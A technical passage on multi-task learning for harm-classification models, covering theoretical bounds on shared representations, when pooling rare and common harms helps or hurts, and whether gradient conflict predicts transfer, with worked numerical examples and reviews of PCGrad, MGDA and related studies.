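Baxter's result puts an upper limit on the gap between error on the training data and error on new data, averaged over tasks. It doesn't guarantee that any feature set suits all the tasks, and error on one harm can rise while the average falls. The limit is also too loose to help decide how many labels to collect. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates the result with explicit constants, and with 50 labels per task the upper limit is at least 0.57 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

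### A theorem for a harm with few labels

A later theorem fits the case of a new or rare harm more closely. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider $K$ source tasks with $n_1$ labels each and one target task with only $n_2$. In terms of harms, the label of a text with input features $x$ for harm $k$ is

$$y = w_k \cdot (B^\top x) + z$$

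The matrix $B$ turns $p$ input features into $r$ shared ones, with $r$ much smaller than $p$. The head $w_k$ has $r$ weights, and $z$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training first fits $B$ and the source heads together by minimising squared error, then freezes $B$ and fits only the target head.

The theorem bounds the excess error, meaning how much worse the result predicts the target harm than the true $B$ and head would. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected excess error is at most a constant times

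$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{r\,p\,\log(\kappa n_1)}{c\,K\,n_1} + \frac{r + \log(1/\delta)}{n_2}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the error from learning the shared features. $B$ has $rp$ entries, and all $Kn_1$ source labels help to estimate them. The right-hand fraction is the error from learning the target head, which has only $r$ weights, but only the target's labels can be used to estimate them. $\kappa$ is the ratio of the source inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest, and $c$ measures how well the source texts cover the kinds of variation found in the target texts. Without sharing, the target's labels would have to determine all $p$ weights, and the error would be about $\sigma^2 p/n_2$.

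Suppose a model has 500 input features and 5 shared features, with 5,000 labels for each of 13 source harms and 50 labels for the target harm. With $\sigma^2 = c = 1$ and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.04 for the shared features plus 0.10 for the head. Learning the target harm alone would take about 3,600 labels to match that total.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

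- The same $r$ features are enough for every harm, including the target. This is the common low-dimensional representation.
- The source heads use all $r$ features about equally. Formally, the smallest singular value of the matrix of source heads, squared, must be at least of order $K/r$. There must also be at least twice as many source harms as shared features, and at least twice as many input features.
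- There are enough labels. Each source harm needs many more labels than there are input features, the target needs many more than there are shared features, and $cn_1$ must be at least $n_2$.
- Extreme inputs are rare (the inputs are "subgaussian"), and the source texts vary in every direction in which the target texts do.
- The target head is drawn from a distribution that doesn't favour any one direction. Without this assumption the bound can be up to $r$ times larger.

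To see why variety matters, suppose there are two shared features, hostility and personal details, and four source harms. If two heads use only hostility and two use only personal details, the smallest squared singular value is 2, exactly $K/r$. If two heads use only hostility and the other two put weights of 0.99 on hostility and 0.14 on personal details, it falls to about 0.02. The source labels then carry little information about personal details, however many labels there are. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) makes the general point that no method can learn a shared direction that no training task uses. Training on several kinds of abuse that all depend on hostility would therefore prepare a privacy head poorly.

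Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the result to nonlinear features and to other losses, including those for yes/no labels. Their bound separates the error from learning the features from the error from learning the heads, and divides the feature error by a measure of task variety. The bound shrinks more slowly than the earlier one, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. It also assumes that the texts for every task come from the same distribution. A developer who collects threats from a forum and privacy violations from chatbot logs breaks that assumption.

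Learning several harms together can also reduce the average error. Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning...*, show that a two-phase form of gradient descent brings the average error over $K$ tasks with $n$ labels each down to order $rp/(Kn)$, which no method can improve on except by logarithmic factors. Learning each task alone gives $p/n$, so sharing multiplies the error by roughly $r/K$, where $r$ is the number of shared features. If fourteen harms need only five shared features, the error falls to about 36% of what it was, but if they need fourteen, sharing doesn't reduce it.

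### Fifty labels and five thousand

These theorems assume that the harms share features. A simpler example shows what happens when a developer treats two different harms as the same. Suppose the developer wants to estimate one number for each harm, such as the average severity of a certain kind of message. The rare harm has 50 labels and the common one has 5,000. Each label equals its harm's true number plus noise with variance 1, and the two true numbers differ by $d$.

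When we estimate the rare harm alone, we take the mean of its 50 labels. This estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, $1/50 = 0.02$.

Full pooling instead uses the mean of all 5,050 labels for both harms. The variance drops to $1/5050$, or about 0.0002. But 5,000 of the labels are centred on the wrong number, which shifts the mean by $\frac{5000}{5050}d$. The expected squared error for the rare harm is the variance plus the square of this bias:

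$$\frac{1}{5050} + \left(\frac{5000}{5050}\right)^2 d^2 \approx 0.0002 + 0.98\,d^2$$

If the harms are identical, pooling cuts the error from 0.02 to 0.0002. At $d = 0.3$ the error is about 0.088, more than four times the error without pooling. Setting the two errors equal gives a break-even difference of about 0.14. For any label counts $n_{\text{rare}}$ and $n_{\text{common}}$, the algebra simplifies to

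$$d_{\text{break-even}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{rare}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{common}}}}$$

The formula is symmetric, so pooling starts to hurt both harms at the same difference, but it can change the rare harm's error far more. The common harm's error when learned alone is 0.0002. Pooling lowers it by 1% if the harms are identical and raises it by about 3% at $d = 0.3$. An average dominated by the common harm would barely show the rare harm's improvement or deterioration.

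The case for pooling also weakens as the rare harm's own labels accumulate. With 5,000 labels for the common harm throughout:

| Labels for the rare harm | Error alone | Break-even difference | Pooled error if $d = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.142 | 0.0100 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.047 | 0.0084 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.0026 |

When the difference is 0.1, pooling halves the error with 50 labels but makes it 13 times larger with 5,000. Pooling starts to increase the error at about 102 labels. A developer who pooled two harms when one was new should therefore retest that decision as more labels arrive.

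The labels alone are a poor guide to whether $d$ is small enough. The obvious estimate of $d$ is the difference between the two sample means, but its standard error equals the break-even difference. With 50 rare labels, a measured difference of 0.1 is compatible with a true difference of either zero or 0.3. Judging whether $d$ is small enough therefore also requires knowledge of what the two harms have in common.

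Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out the same trade-off for regression with many features in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*. Both tasks share one direction in the feature space, and each task's head is a single number that scales it. In their example, the target task has 300 labels and 100 features, with a noise variance of 0.25. By their formulas, adding data from another task always helps if the distance between the two tasks' true weights is below about 0.35, and always hurts if it is above about 0.61. In between, a moderate amount helps but too much hurts. With 3,000 target labels, the first threshold would fall to about 0.09.

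For the middle range, they propose adding the other task's data in stages and stopping when performance on the target drops. In 15 text classification experiments, this used 65% less computation than an ordinary training procedure, without losing accuracy.

The lesson about accumulating labels fits results on real tasks less well. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, predicted whether chemical compounds act on each of 244 proteins, with about 900 labels per protein on average. Sharing a hidden layer significantly improved the ranking of active above inactive compounds for 137 proteins, before correction for the number of tests. They also fitted a curve to each task's performance as its data grew. The gains from sharing were correlated with a higher estimated ceiling on performance (a rank correlation of 0.51) and had almost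 no correlation with the speed of learning. If sharing only saved labels, the gains should have gone with faster learning. The ceilings are extrapolations, so a slow rise beyond the available data could look like a limit. Still, a shared network may keep an advantage for longer than the one-number example suggests.

### Separate heads and the capacity of the backbone

Few designers would force two harms to have the same score. With separate heads on a shared backbone, each harm can weight the features differently and have its own constant. If threats and harassment differ only by a constant $d$, the heads' constants account for the whole difference, and even $d = 0.3$ causes no bias.

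The drawback is that each head must learn its weights from its own labels. In the one-number example, the heads would have nothing left to share, and the rare harm's error would return to 0.02. With many input features, sharing helps again because the common harm's labels still help to find useful features. But a head on a modern backbone can have about 4,096 weights, far more than 50 labels can determine without further restrictions. Du, Hu and colleagues also prove results in which penalties on the size of the weights replace the limit on the number of shared features. The gain then depends roughly on how many directions the tasks use heavily, so a wide backbone doesn't rule it out.

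A narrow backbone can still cause interference between tasks. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies linear models in which the shared part passes $r$ features to the heads. If $r$ is at least the number of tasks, the joint loss can be minimised by giving every task its single-task solution, with no interference and no transfer. With fewer features than tasks, the tasks may have to share features that suit none of them perfectly.

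Suppose abuse depends only on hostility, while doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them) depends on hostility with weight 0.6 and on personal details with weight 0.8. The two features are independent and have equal variance, the labels have no noise, and the backbone can pass only one combination of the features to the heads. With equal numbers of labels, the best combination lies halfway between the two tasks, and each head misses 20% of the variation in its harm. With 5,000 labels for abuse and 50 for doxxing, the best combination is almost pure hostility, so the abuse head misses almost none of the variation and the doxxing head misses about 64%. If the backbone could pass on a second combination, both errors would disappear.

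Wu, Zhang and Ré tested the effect of capacity on six sentence-classification tasks, using a small recurrent network. The best shared network had 100 output features, while the best single-task networks had 1,205 in total. With the shared network, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 78.7% on customer reviews but fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on recognising types of question. Most of the other tasks concerned opinions, so the question task probably had least in common with the rest. Two of the largest gains were on movie-review datasets drawn from the same collection of sentences, so some of that gain may reflect overlap between one task's training data and the other's test data.

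They conclude from these results that the shared part must be limited for transfer to occur. Caruana, however, found gains even when the shared network was larger than all the single-task networks combined. The two findings are compatible because the linear result shows only that a solution without transfer exists. Training need not reach that solution, particularly if the developer stops early, as Caruana did in the road experiment.

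*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also links incompatibility to limited capacity, using a test borrowed from quantum physics. If one shared representation can jointly support four yes/no outputs, a certain combination of their correlations cannot exceed 2. In the experiments, some low-capacity networks exceeded this limit once they had begun to fit the tasks, and the violations disappeared as capacity grew. By the linear count, a backbone with thousands of features has more than enough capacity for a dozen harm heads. But the tasks can still interfere in a deep network, where they also compete over how earlier layers process the text.

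Sharing can also be partial. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, consider it unrealistic to assume that all tasks need the same features as the number of tasks grows. Their methods allow each task's features to differ somewhat and a few tasks to be unrelated to the rest. In their linear setting, the methods beat single-task learning when the features are similar enough and otherwise do at least as well, which standard joint training of a backbone doesn't guarantee.

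### Inconsistent definitions and unequal noise

The theorem from Du, Hu and colleagues assumes that labelling mistakes average to zero for every text. Careless mistakes may average out this way, but disagreements about what counts as harm don't. Suppose half the privacy annotators mark any home address as a violation and the other half exempt addresses that are already public. The average label for a public address then approaches 0.5. More labels make that average more precise but don't settle which definition the developer wants.

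Inconsistent definitions can also undermine the shared representation. To apply the narrower definition, the backbone needs a feature for whether an address is public, which it may never learn from labels for threats or hate speech. Threats and harassment will also look less alike than they are if the team labelling threats counts any disclosed address as a threat while the team labelling harassment ignores addresses. This would increase $d$ in the one-number example.

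For averaging over harms to reduce error, the labelling errors must also be independent across harms. If one team labels every harm and marks any text with a swear word as harmful, the labels for every harm will contain the same errors, and the shared feature will reproduce them.

The theorem further assumes that the noise has the same variance for every harm. When it doesn't, pooling can hurt even if the harms are identical. Take two harms with $d = 0$ and 500 labels each, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. The cleaner harm's error alone is $1/500 = 0.002$. The plain average of all 1,000 labels has an error of

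$$\frac{500 \cdot 1 + 500 \cdot 9}{1000^2} = 0.005$$

Weighting each label by the inverse of its noise variance reduces the error to 0.0018, slightly lower than with learning alone. The usual joint loss sets every weight $w_k$ to 1, so it does not correct for differences in noise.

Wu, Zhang and Ré tested a correction that gives more weight to tasks whose labels follow the main patterns the tasks share. Using chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, they took ten random pairs of diseases and replaced 20% of one disease's labels in each pair with random ones. The method beat equal weights by an average of 1.0 point of AUC, the probability that a scan with the disease scores above one without it, expressed as a percentage. In harm predictors, the method could give a low weight to a rare harm with perfect labels if that harm depends on features no other harm uses, because its labels would also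 depart from the common patterns.

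## Gradient conflict and what it predicts

To find out whether sharing representations has made a predictor worse at detecting threats, a developer has to train a second model on threats alone, and checking fourteen harms this way takes fourteen such models. Researchers have looked for a sign that needs less computation and can be measured during joint training. The usual candidate is gradient conflict, in which two tasks' gradients oppose each other on the shared weights. Their experiments used images, standard language tasks, molecules and metal alloys. None of the studies in this section measured gradient conflict in a cost model, so their results apply to harm scores only by analogy.

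### Direction and length

Gradients can differ in direction and in length. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, measure the difference in direction by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and the difference in length by a ratio $\Phi$:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

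The gradients conflict in direction when the cosine is negative. $\Phi$ is 1 when they are equally long and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. Some researchers call a large difference in length a conflict in magnitude.

Suppose a backbone has only two weights, and the gradient of the threat loss is $g_1 = (1, 0)$ while that of the privacy loss is $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.5 and their cosine about −0.45, so they conflict. Plain joint training moves the weights against the sum of the two gradients, $(0.5, 1)$. For a small step size $\eta$, each loss falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of its own gradient with that sum, which is $0.5\eta$ for the threat loss and $0.75\eta$ for the privacy loss. Both losses fall despite the conflict, though training on threats alone would have reduced the threat loss by $\eta$.

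Now let the privacy gradient be $(-3, 1)$. The sum is $(-2, 1)$, so the threat loss rises by $2\eta$ while the privacy loss falls by $7\eta$. The joint loss still falls, by $5\eta$.

In general the threat loss rises only if $g_1 \cdot g_2 < -\|g_1\|^2$, so the privacy gradient must both oppose the threat gradient and be longer than it. Weighting the losses differently can also prevent the rise. With a privacy gradient of $(-3, 1)$, multiplying the threat loss by a factor between 3 and 3.33 makes both losses fall.

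Yu and colleagues say that conflict does no harm on its own. They expect harm when the two gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope of the joint loss changes quickly along the step. The step then helps the task with the longer gradient less than the gradients predict, and harms the other task more.

### Gradient surgery and two alternatives

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$ it works like this:

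1. Compute the dot product. If it were zero or positive, PCGrad would leave both gradients alone. Here it is −0.5.
2. Project the threat gradient onto the directions at right angles to the privacy gradient:
$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 = (1,0) + 0.4\,(-0.5,1) = (0.8,\,0.4)$$
3. Project the privacy gradient in the same way, using the original threat gradient:
$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1 = (-0.5,1) + 0.5\,(1,0) = (0,\,1)$$
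4. Add the results, which gives $(0.8, 1.4)$, and step against that.

The threat loss now falls by $0.8\eta$ and the privacy loss by $1.0\eta$. Both decreases are larger than under the plain sum, but mostly because PCGrad's update is 44% longer. Per unit of length, the threat loss falls slightly faster than under the plain sum (0.50 against 0.45) and the privacy loss slightly slower (0.62 against 0.67). A higher learning rate would also give the plain sum a longer step.

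The same update is $1.5g_1 + 1.4g_2$, a weighted sum of the original gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step. For the privacy gradient $(-3, 1)$, the weights are 4 and 1.3, and their ratio of about 3.1 is inside the narrow range that lowers both losses.

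Other methods choose the weights directly. IMTL-L learns a weight for each loss along with the network, and the best weight is one divided by the current loss. This would strongly favour rare harms. If 1% of texts violate privacy, a predictor that gives every text a probability of 1% has a loss of only 0.056, so privacy would get a weight of about 18. A harm present in half the texts would start with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 1.4.

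MGDA looks for a balanced direction instead. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, it takes the shortest. When that average is a true mixture of both gradients, it lowers the two losses at the same rate. The falls in each loss, as multiples of $\eta$, are:

| Privacy gradient | Method | Update | Threat loss falls by | Privacy loss falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
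| (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| (−3, 1) | Plain sum | (−2, 1) | −2 | 7 |
| (−3, 1) | PCGrad | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| (−3, 1) | MGDA | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With $(-3, 1)$, both alternatives protect the threat loss but do much worse on privacy. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on the developer's priorities, which neither method takes into account.

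The theory gives PCGrad weaker support than it appears to. For two tasks with convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches the minimum of the joint loss or stops where the gradients are exactly opposed, provided the step size is at most $1/M$, where $M$ limits how fast the joint gradient can change. A separate theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step beats one plain step. These include $\cos\phi \le -\Phi$, which $(-3, 1)$ meets and $(-0.5, 1)$ doesn't, and a minimum step size that is always at least $2/M$, so no step size satisfies both theorems. On a quadratic loss, a plain step that meets the second theorem's conditions overshoots and fails to lower the joint loss, so the theorem only shows that PCGrad does better than a bad step.

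With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient to remove the part that opposes another task's gradient, taking the other tasks in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that this order matters a good deal in practice, which suggests that removing the opposing part isn't always right.

### Tests against a plain weighted sum

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning. In 2022, two teams re-examined such gains using a properly tuned simple baseline for comparison.

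Kurin and colleagues kept all task weights equal and added standard regularisation, such as dropout (switching off random units during training) and a penalty on large network weights. On CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 yes/no attributes, no special method consistently beat the plain sum, and PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. No method was consistently best on overlapping digits, street scenes or simulated robot tasks either. With 50 robot tasks, a plain run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run took more than a week.

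Kurin and colleagues also tested why the special methods sometimes help. Without regularisation, these methods overfitted later than the plain sum. Adding a weight penalty to the plain sum delayed overfitting in much the same way. GradDrop, another method, masks parts of the gradients according to whether the tasks' signs agree. When they masked parts of the gradients regardless of sign, the results on CelebA were nearly the same, so GradDrop's benefit did not depend on finding conflicts, at least on that dataset.

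Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead. They trained small translation models from English into French and Chinese, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates, and plotted the curve of best trade-offs between the two losses. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all produced results on that curve, at points that some fixed mixture could also reach. In most runs, the weights these methods set hardly changed during training.

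Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had about 610,000 training examples, compared with 40.9 million for French. One fixed mixture, which gave Romanian a weight of about 0.3, was best for both languages on new text. The special methods ended up near equal weights and did clearly worse. A harm predictor with one rare harm is in a similar position, so weighting the two losses equally may not be the best choice.

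Weak baselines explain many of the earlier reports. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, choosing a learning rate from a sparse grid of three values caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. On CelebA, four earlier papers reported average errors between 8.71% and 9.99% for a plain sum. Xin and colleagues' own test errors were 9.23% for the plain sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA, so the three methods differed by less than the earlier papers' results for the plain sum alone.

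Later work contradicts part of this conclusion. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tuned and compared 16 options. When one network had to classify one digit and redraw another, most of the specialized methods beat an equal-weight sum of the losses. On street scenes, a gap appeared only after they added a third task, and it grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. They also found that well-chosen fixed weights remain competitive, so the problem was the equal weights, which is consistent with Xin and colleagues' results.

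In another of their experiments, two tasks interfered badly, and a network that redrew both digits did about 20% worse than single-task networks. All the optimisers performed about as badly as the plain sum of the losses. The two tasks had similar losses and gradient lengths, so the optimisers settled near equal weights.

Finding good fixed weights takes a lot of compute. A grid of three values for each of fourteen harms has 4.8 million combinations. *AutoScale* (2025) calls this search the major open challenge for weighted sums and proposes a way to find the weights within a single training run. It also notes that, in theory, some points on the curve of best trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weights when the curve is not convex.

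### Conflict as a predictor of transfer

A method that removes conflict could fail even if conflict were a reliable warning sign. Mueller and colleagues tested whether conflict is a reliable warning sign in their 2024 study of training trajectories. Besides the clothing images, they used three sets of digits, letters and clothes, CIFAR-100 (object photographs, split into 20 tasks of about 2,500 images each), CelebA, street scenes and GLUE (a benchmark of language tasks). They trained every model with three seeds.

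They first asked when transfer appears during training. Shared and single-task models with the same training loss performed differently on new data. If conflict harmed performance by preventing the optimiser from reaching a low training loss, they should have done equally well. On the clothing images, the gap in test accuracy was already visible when the training loss was more than 1,000 times its final value, and it persisted. Tasks in the other settings showed the same pattern, with both positive and negative transfer.

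Mueller and colleagues then looked for other properties of training that could explain the gap. One was sharpness, or how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, which researchers often link to poor results on new data. On CIFAR-100, sharing raised sharpness by similar amounts for two tasks, 0.04 for recognising large carnivores and 0.05 for large herbivores, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the carnivores and rose by 3.9 for the herbivores. Two other measures, based on how gradients vary between examples and on their size early in training, explained the gap no better.

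To test conflict directly, they picked three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each with random sets of other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. At every epoch they computed the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks. Lower cosines went with sharper solutions and worse values on the other two measures, so conflict was correlated with difficulty in optimisation, but it had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was recognising fish, the set of other tasks with the lowest cosine gave the highest accuracy.

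Three target tasks is a small sample. The measure also depends on the number of tasks, because the combined gradient includes the target's own. If $K$ gradients are equally long and all at right angles, the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined one is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Adding such tasks lowers the cosine even though no two of them oppose each other, so part of its link with optimisation could reflect the number of tasks. A cleaner test would hold that number fixed.

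Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used a collection of images in several styles, with paintings or quick sketches as the target and the remaining styles as a helper task. Starting from the same half-trained network each time, they took one joint training step and recorded the gradient cosine and the change in performance on validation images. The two were not strongly correlated, and some of the worst transfer occurred when the gradients were closely aligned.

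Jiang and colleagues then replaced the helper task with a penalty on large weights. The penalty's gradient often opposes the target's, but the penalty can still improve results on new data by reducing overfitting. A second harm's labels could do the same, slowing the fit to the training texts but improving scores on new ones. Distribution shift was the better predictor in their experiments. A helper task did damage when it made the training mixture less like the target's test data. For sketches, every weight they tried on the other styles made that mismatch worse, and performance fell. However, transfer in a finished model builds up over training, so a single step can't reveal it.

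Language models show the same disconnect. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned T5 on GLUE and on a second collection of nine language tasks. One version had a separate head for each task, and another produced every answer as text through one shared decoder. They measured directional conflict by scaling all the gradients to length 1 and averaging them:

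$$C_{\text{dir}} = \left\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|} \right\|^2 - \frac{1}{K}$$

This equals the average cosine over all pairs of tasks, multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, so despite its name, a higher value means less conflict. With fourteen harms, it would average 91 pairs, so one badly conflicting pair could go unnoticed. They measured conflict in length by how much the gradients' lengths varied.

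Directional conflict in the encoder followed almost the same course in both versions. Mueller and colleagues report that transfer was similar too, but their single-task averages don't match the scores they list for each task. By the listed scores, sharing lowered the average on GLUE by 0.9 points in the version with separate heads and raised it by 1.0 in the text-to-text version. On the nine other tasks, sharing raised the average by 1.6 and 4.3 points respectively. The corrected figures make conflict look even less useful for predicting transfer, because transfer differed between the versions while conflict barely did. Differences in gradient length predicted transfer no better. The version with separate heads had more even gradients on GLUE early in training and less even ones on the other tasks, but it did worse than the text-to-text version on both.

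### Evidence that similar gradients do predict transfer

The clearest contrary result comes from chemistry. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity and side effects. For each pair of tasks, they compared the gradient cosine during joint training with the benefit of sharing. They measured that benefit as the shared model's AUC minus the average AUC of the two single-task models. The correlation was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

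The losing group includes pairs whose gradients were at right angles or slightly aligned, so a cosine of zero, the usual threshold for conflict, did not separate the pairs that benefited from those that were harmed. The benefit is also averaged over two tasks, so one task's gain could mask the other's loss.

Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients show how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They started with a dataset of side effects in which every molecule had every label. The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients closely tracked the correlation between their labels ($r = 0.94$). They then split the dataset so that the tasks shared fewer and fewer molecules. The relationship was consistently strong above 40% overlap but no longer significant below 30%.

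This could reconcile the conflicting studies. In those that found little or no relationship, the 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 use different photographs, the styles in Jiang and colleagues' experiments use different images, and most of the language tasks use different texts. A harm dataset such as BeaverTails, in contrast, labels every text for all 14 harms, so the overlap is complete. There is almost no overlap when a developer combines a threat dataset from one source with a privacy dataset from another.

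Zhang and Cheng go too far in claiming that gradients from separate examples carry no information about how tasks are related. Two random halves of one dataset share no examples, yet large batches from each would give closely aligned gradients early in training, and reversing the yes/no labels in one half would make the gradients oppose each other. Zhang and Cheng also attribute half of the decline in their splitting experiment to their reference measure, the correlation between labels, which becomes unstable when few molecules have both labels. The 30 to 40% threshold may well differ for text.

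When labels fully overlap, a developer can instead compute the correlation between two harms' labels, which takes less compute because it requires no training. The cosines tracked this correlation.

Gama and Grassi offer weaker support. They averaged the cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient, and found lower values on the problems where the equal-weight sum did worst relative to the special methods. That links the cosine to the benefit of better weighting, but doesn't show whether the tasks should share a network at all. Some of the harder problems also had more tasks, which lowers this cosine automatically.

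### What a cosine near zero can establish

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from gradient cosines near zero. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained one network to predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness and whether it forms a glass. For hardness, sharing reduced $R^2$, the proportion of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.832 to 0.724. The cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients averaged −0.0002, which Kang takes as confirmation that the tasks have no synergy and may conflict slightly. *TRINITY* (2026), a paper on finding highlights in videos, also reports cosines that settled near zero, but concludes that its three tasks hardly interfere.

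If the true cosine between two tasks' gradients is zero, a small step for one task leaves the other's loss unchanged to first order. A measured cosine near zero is much weaker evidence that the tasks don't affect each other, because noise also produces values near zero. Kang's shared layers have about 19,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.007 of zero.

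Gradients computed from Kang's data are probably noisy, because 52,388 alloys had a resistivity measurement but only 800, mostly different alloys, had a hardness measurement. A random batch of 32 would contain a hardness label about half the time or less, and then usually just one. If random noise contributes nine times as much to each gradient's squared length as the true gradient does, a true cosine of −0.6 will measure about −0.06. A developer can check for such noise by computing the cosine between gradients from two separate batches of the same task. If two batches of threat data give a cosine of only 0.1, then a cosine of −0.06 between threats and privacy indicates a strong conflict.

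An average can also be zero because conflict on some texts cancels agreement on others, or because early conflict cancels later agreement.

Kang offers two further pieces of evidence for conflict. One is a pair of angles, 66° and 75°, calculated between the gradients of idealised formulas for resistivity and hardness. These gradients are taken with respect to an alloy's composition, not a network's weights. Both angles also have positive cosines, which means the gradients point partly in the same direction. The 66° angle isn't well defined, because the integral for the length of one gradient is infinite.

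The other is that PCGrad raised the $R^2$ for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855 in a second set of experiments with milder task weights, while the $R^2$ for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. PCGrad removes a fraction of each gradient equal to the size of the cosine, so it should change little with cosines near zero. The gain must come from steps with much stronger conflict than average, from one gradient being many times longer than the other, or from a side effect such as regularisation, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

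Balancing the data worked as well as PCGrad. With 5,000 resistivity samples instead of 52,388, the shared network reached 0.866 for hardness without PCGrad. A separate test also weakens the idea that the two tasks need incompatible features. Kang trained a backbone on resistivity, froze it and added a hardness head, which reached 0.860. A network trained on hardness alone reached 0.868 in that test, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hardness-only network also did better than PCGrad and the single-task baseline of 0.832 in the main comparison.

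*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), a theoretical analysis of language models, gives another reason for caution about predicting conflict from gradient cosines. It concludes that tasks conflict in supervised fine-tuning and coexist in reinforcement learning. Yet under its assumptions, the cosines between task gradients are positive in supervised fine-tuning, where all the gradients share a large component. In the kind of reinforcement learning it studies, the weights on the sampled responses sum to zero, so this component cancels. With two responses weighted +1 and −1, for example, only the difference between their gradients remains. The cosines are then small, even though the tasks conflict less.

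Cost models trained on comparisons also subtract one response's gradient from another's, so their gradient cosines may not be comparable with those of a classifier trained on single labels.

### Conflict between two harm heads

For a harm predictor with linear heads and yes/no labels, the source of conflict is easy to see. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of harm $k$ for a text, $y_k$ its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $w_k$ the head's weights. The gradient of that harm's loss with respect to the text's features is $(p_k - y_k)\,w_k$, so the dot product for two harms is

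$$(p_1 - y_1)(p_2 - y_2)\,(w_1 \cdot w_2)$$

The message "She lives at 14 Alder Road" violates privacy but threatens nobody. If the predictor gives it a probability of 0.3 for a threat and 0.6 for a privacy violation, the errors are +0.3 and −0.4, and their product is −0.12. If the two heads rely on similar features, so that $w_1 \cdot w_2$ is positive, the gradients conflict. If the message also tells the recipient to lock the door tonight, both labels are 1. When both probabilities are too low, both errors are negative and the gradients agree.

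So conflict depends on the current errors as well as on the harms. It can appear or vanish as the predictor learns, and it changes with the mix of texts in the batch. On texts with one harm but not the other, conflict is a sign that the heads rely on the same features where they need different ones. Training on those texts could also help the backbone learn separate features for the two harms. Once the heads use separate features, $w_1 \cdot w_2$ is zero and the conflict at this level disappears, whatever the labels. However, $w_1 \cdot w_2$ could also be zero because the two harms never had anything in common.

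If the privacy and threat gradients still conflict when measured over large batches, small training steps that reduce the privacy loss tend to raise the threat loss at that point in training. If the privacy gradient is also much larger, the developer has good reason to try other task weights. But the developer can't infer from the conflict that the finished predictor scores new threats worse than a single-task baseline, or tell which harm suffers, because the cosine is the same for both harms while transfer can be positive for one and negative for the other.

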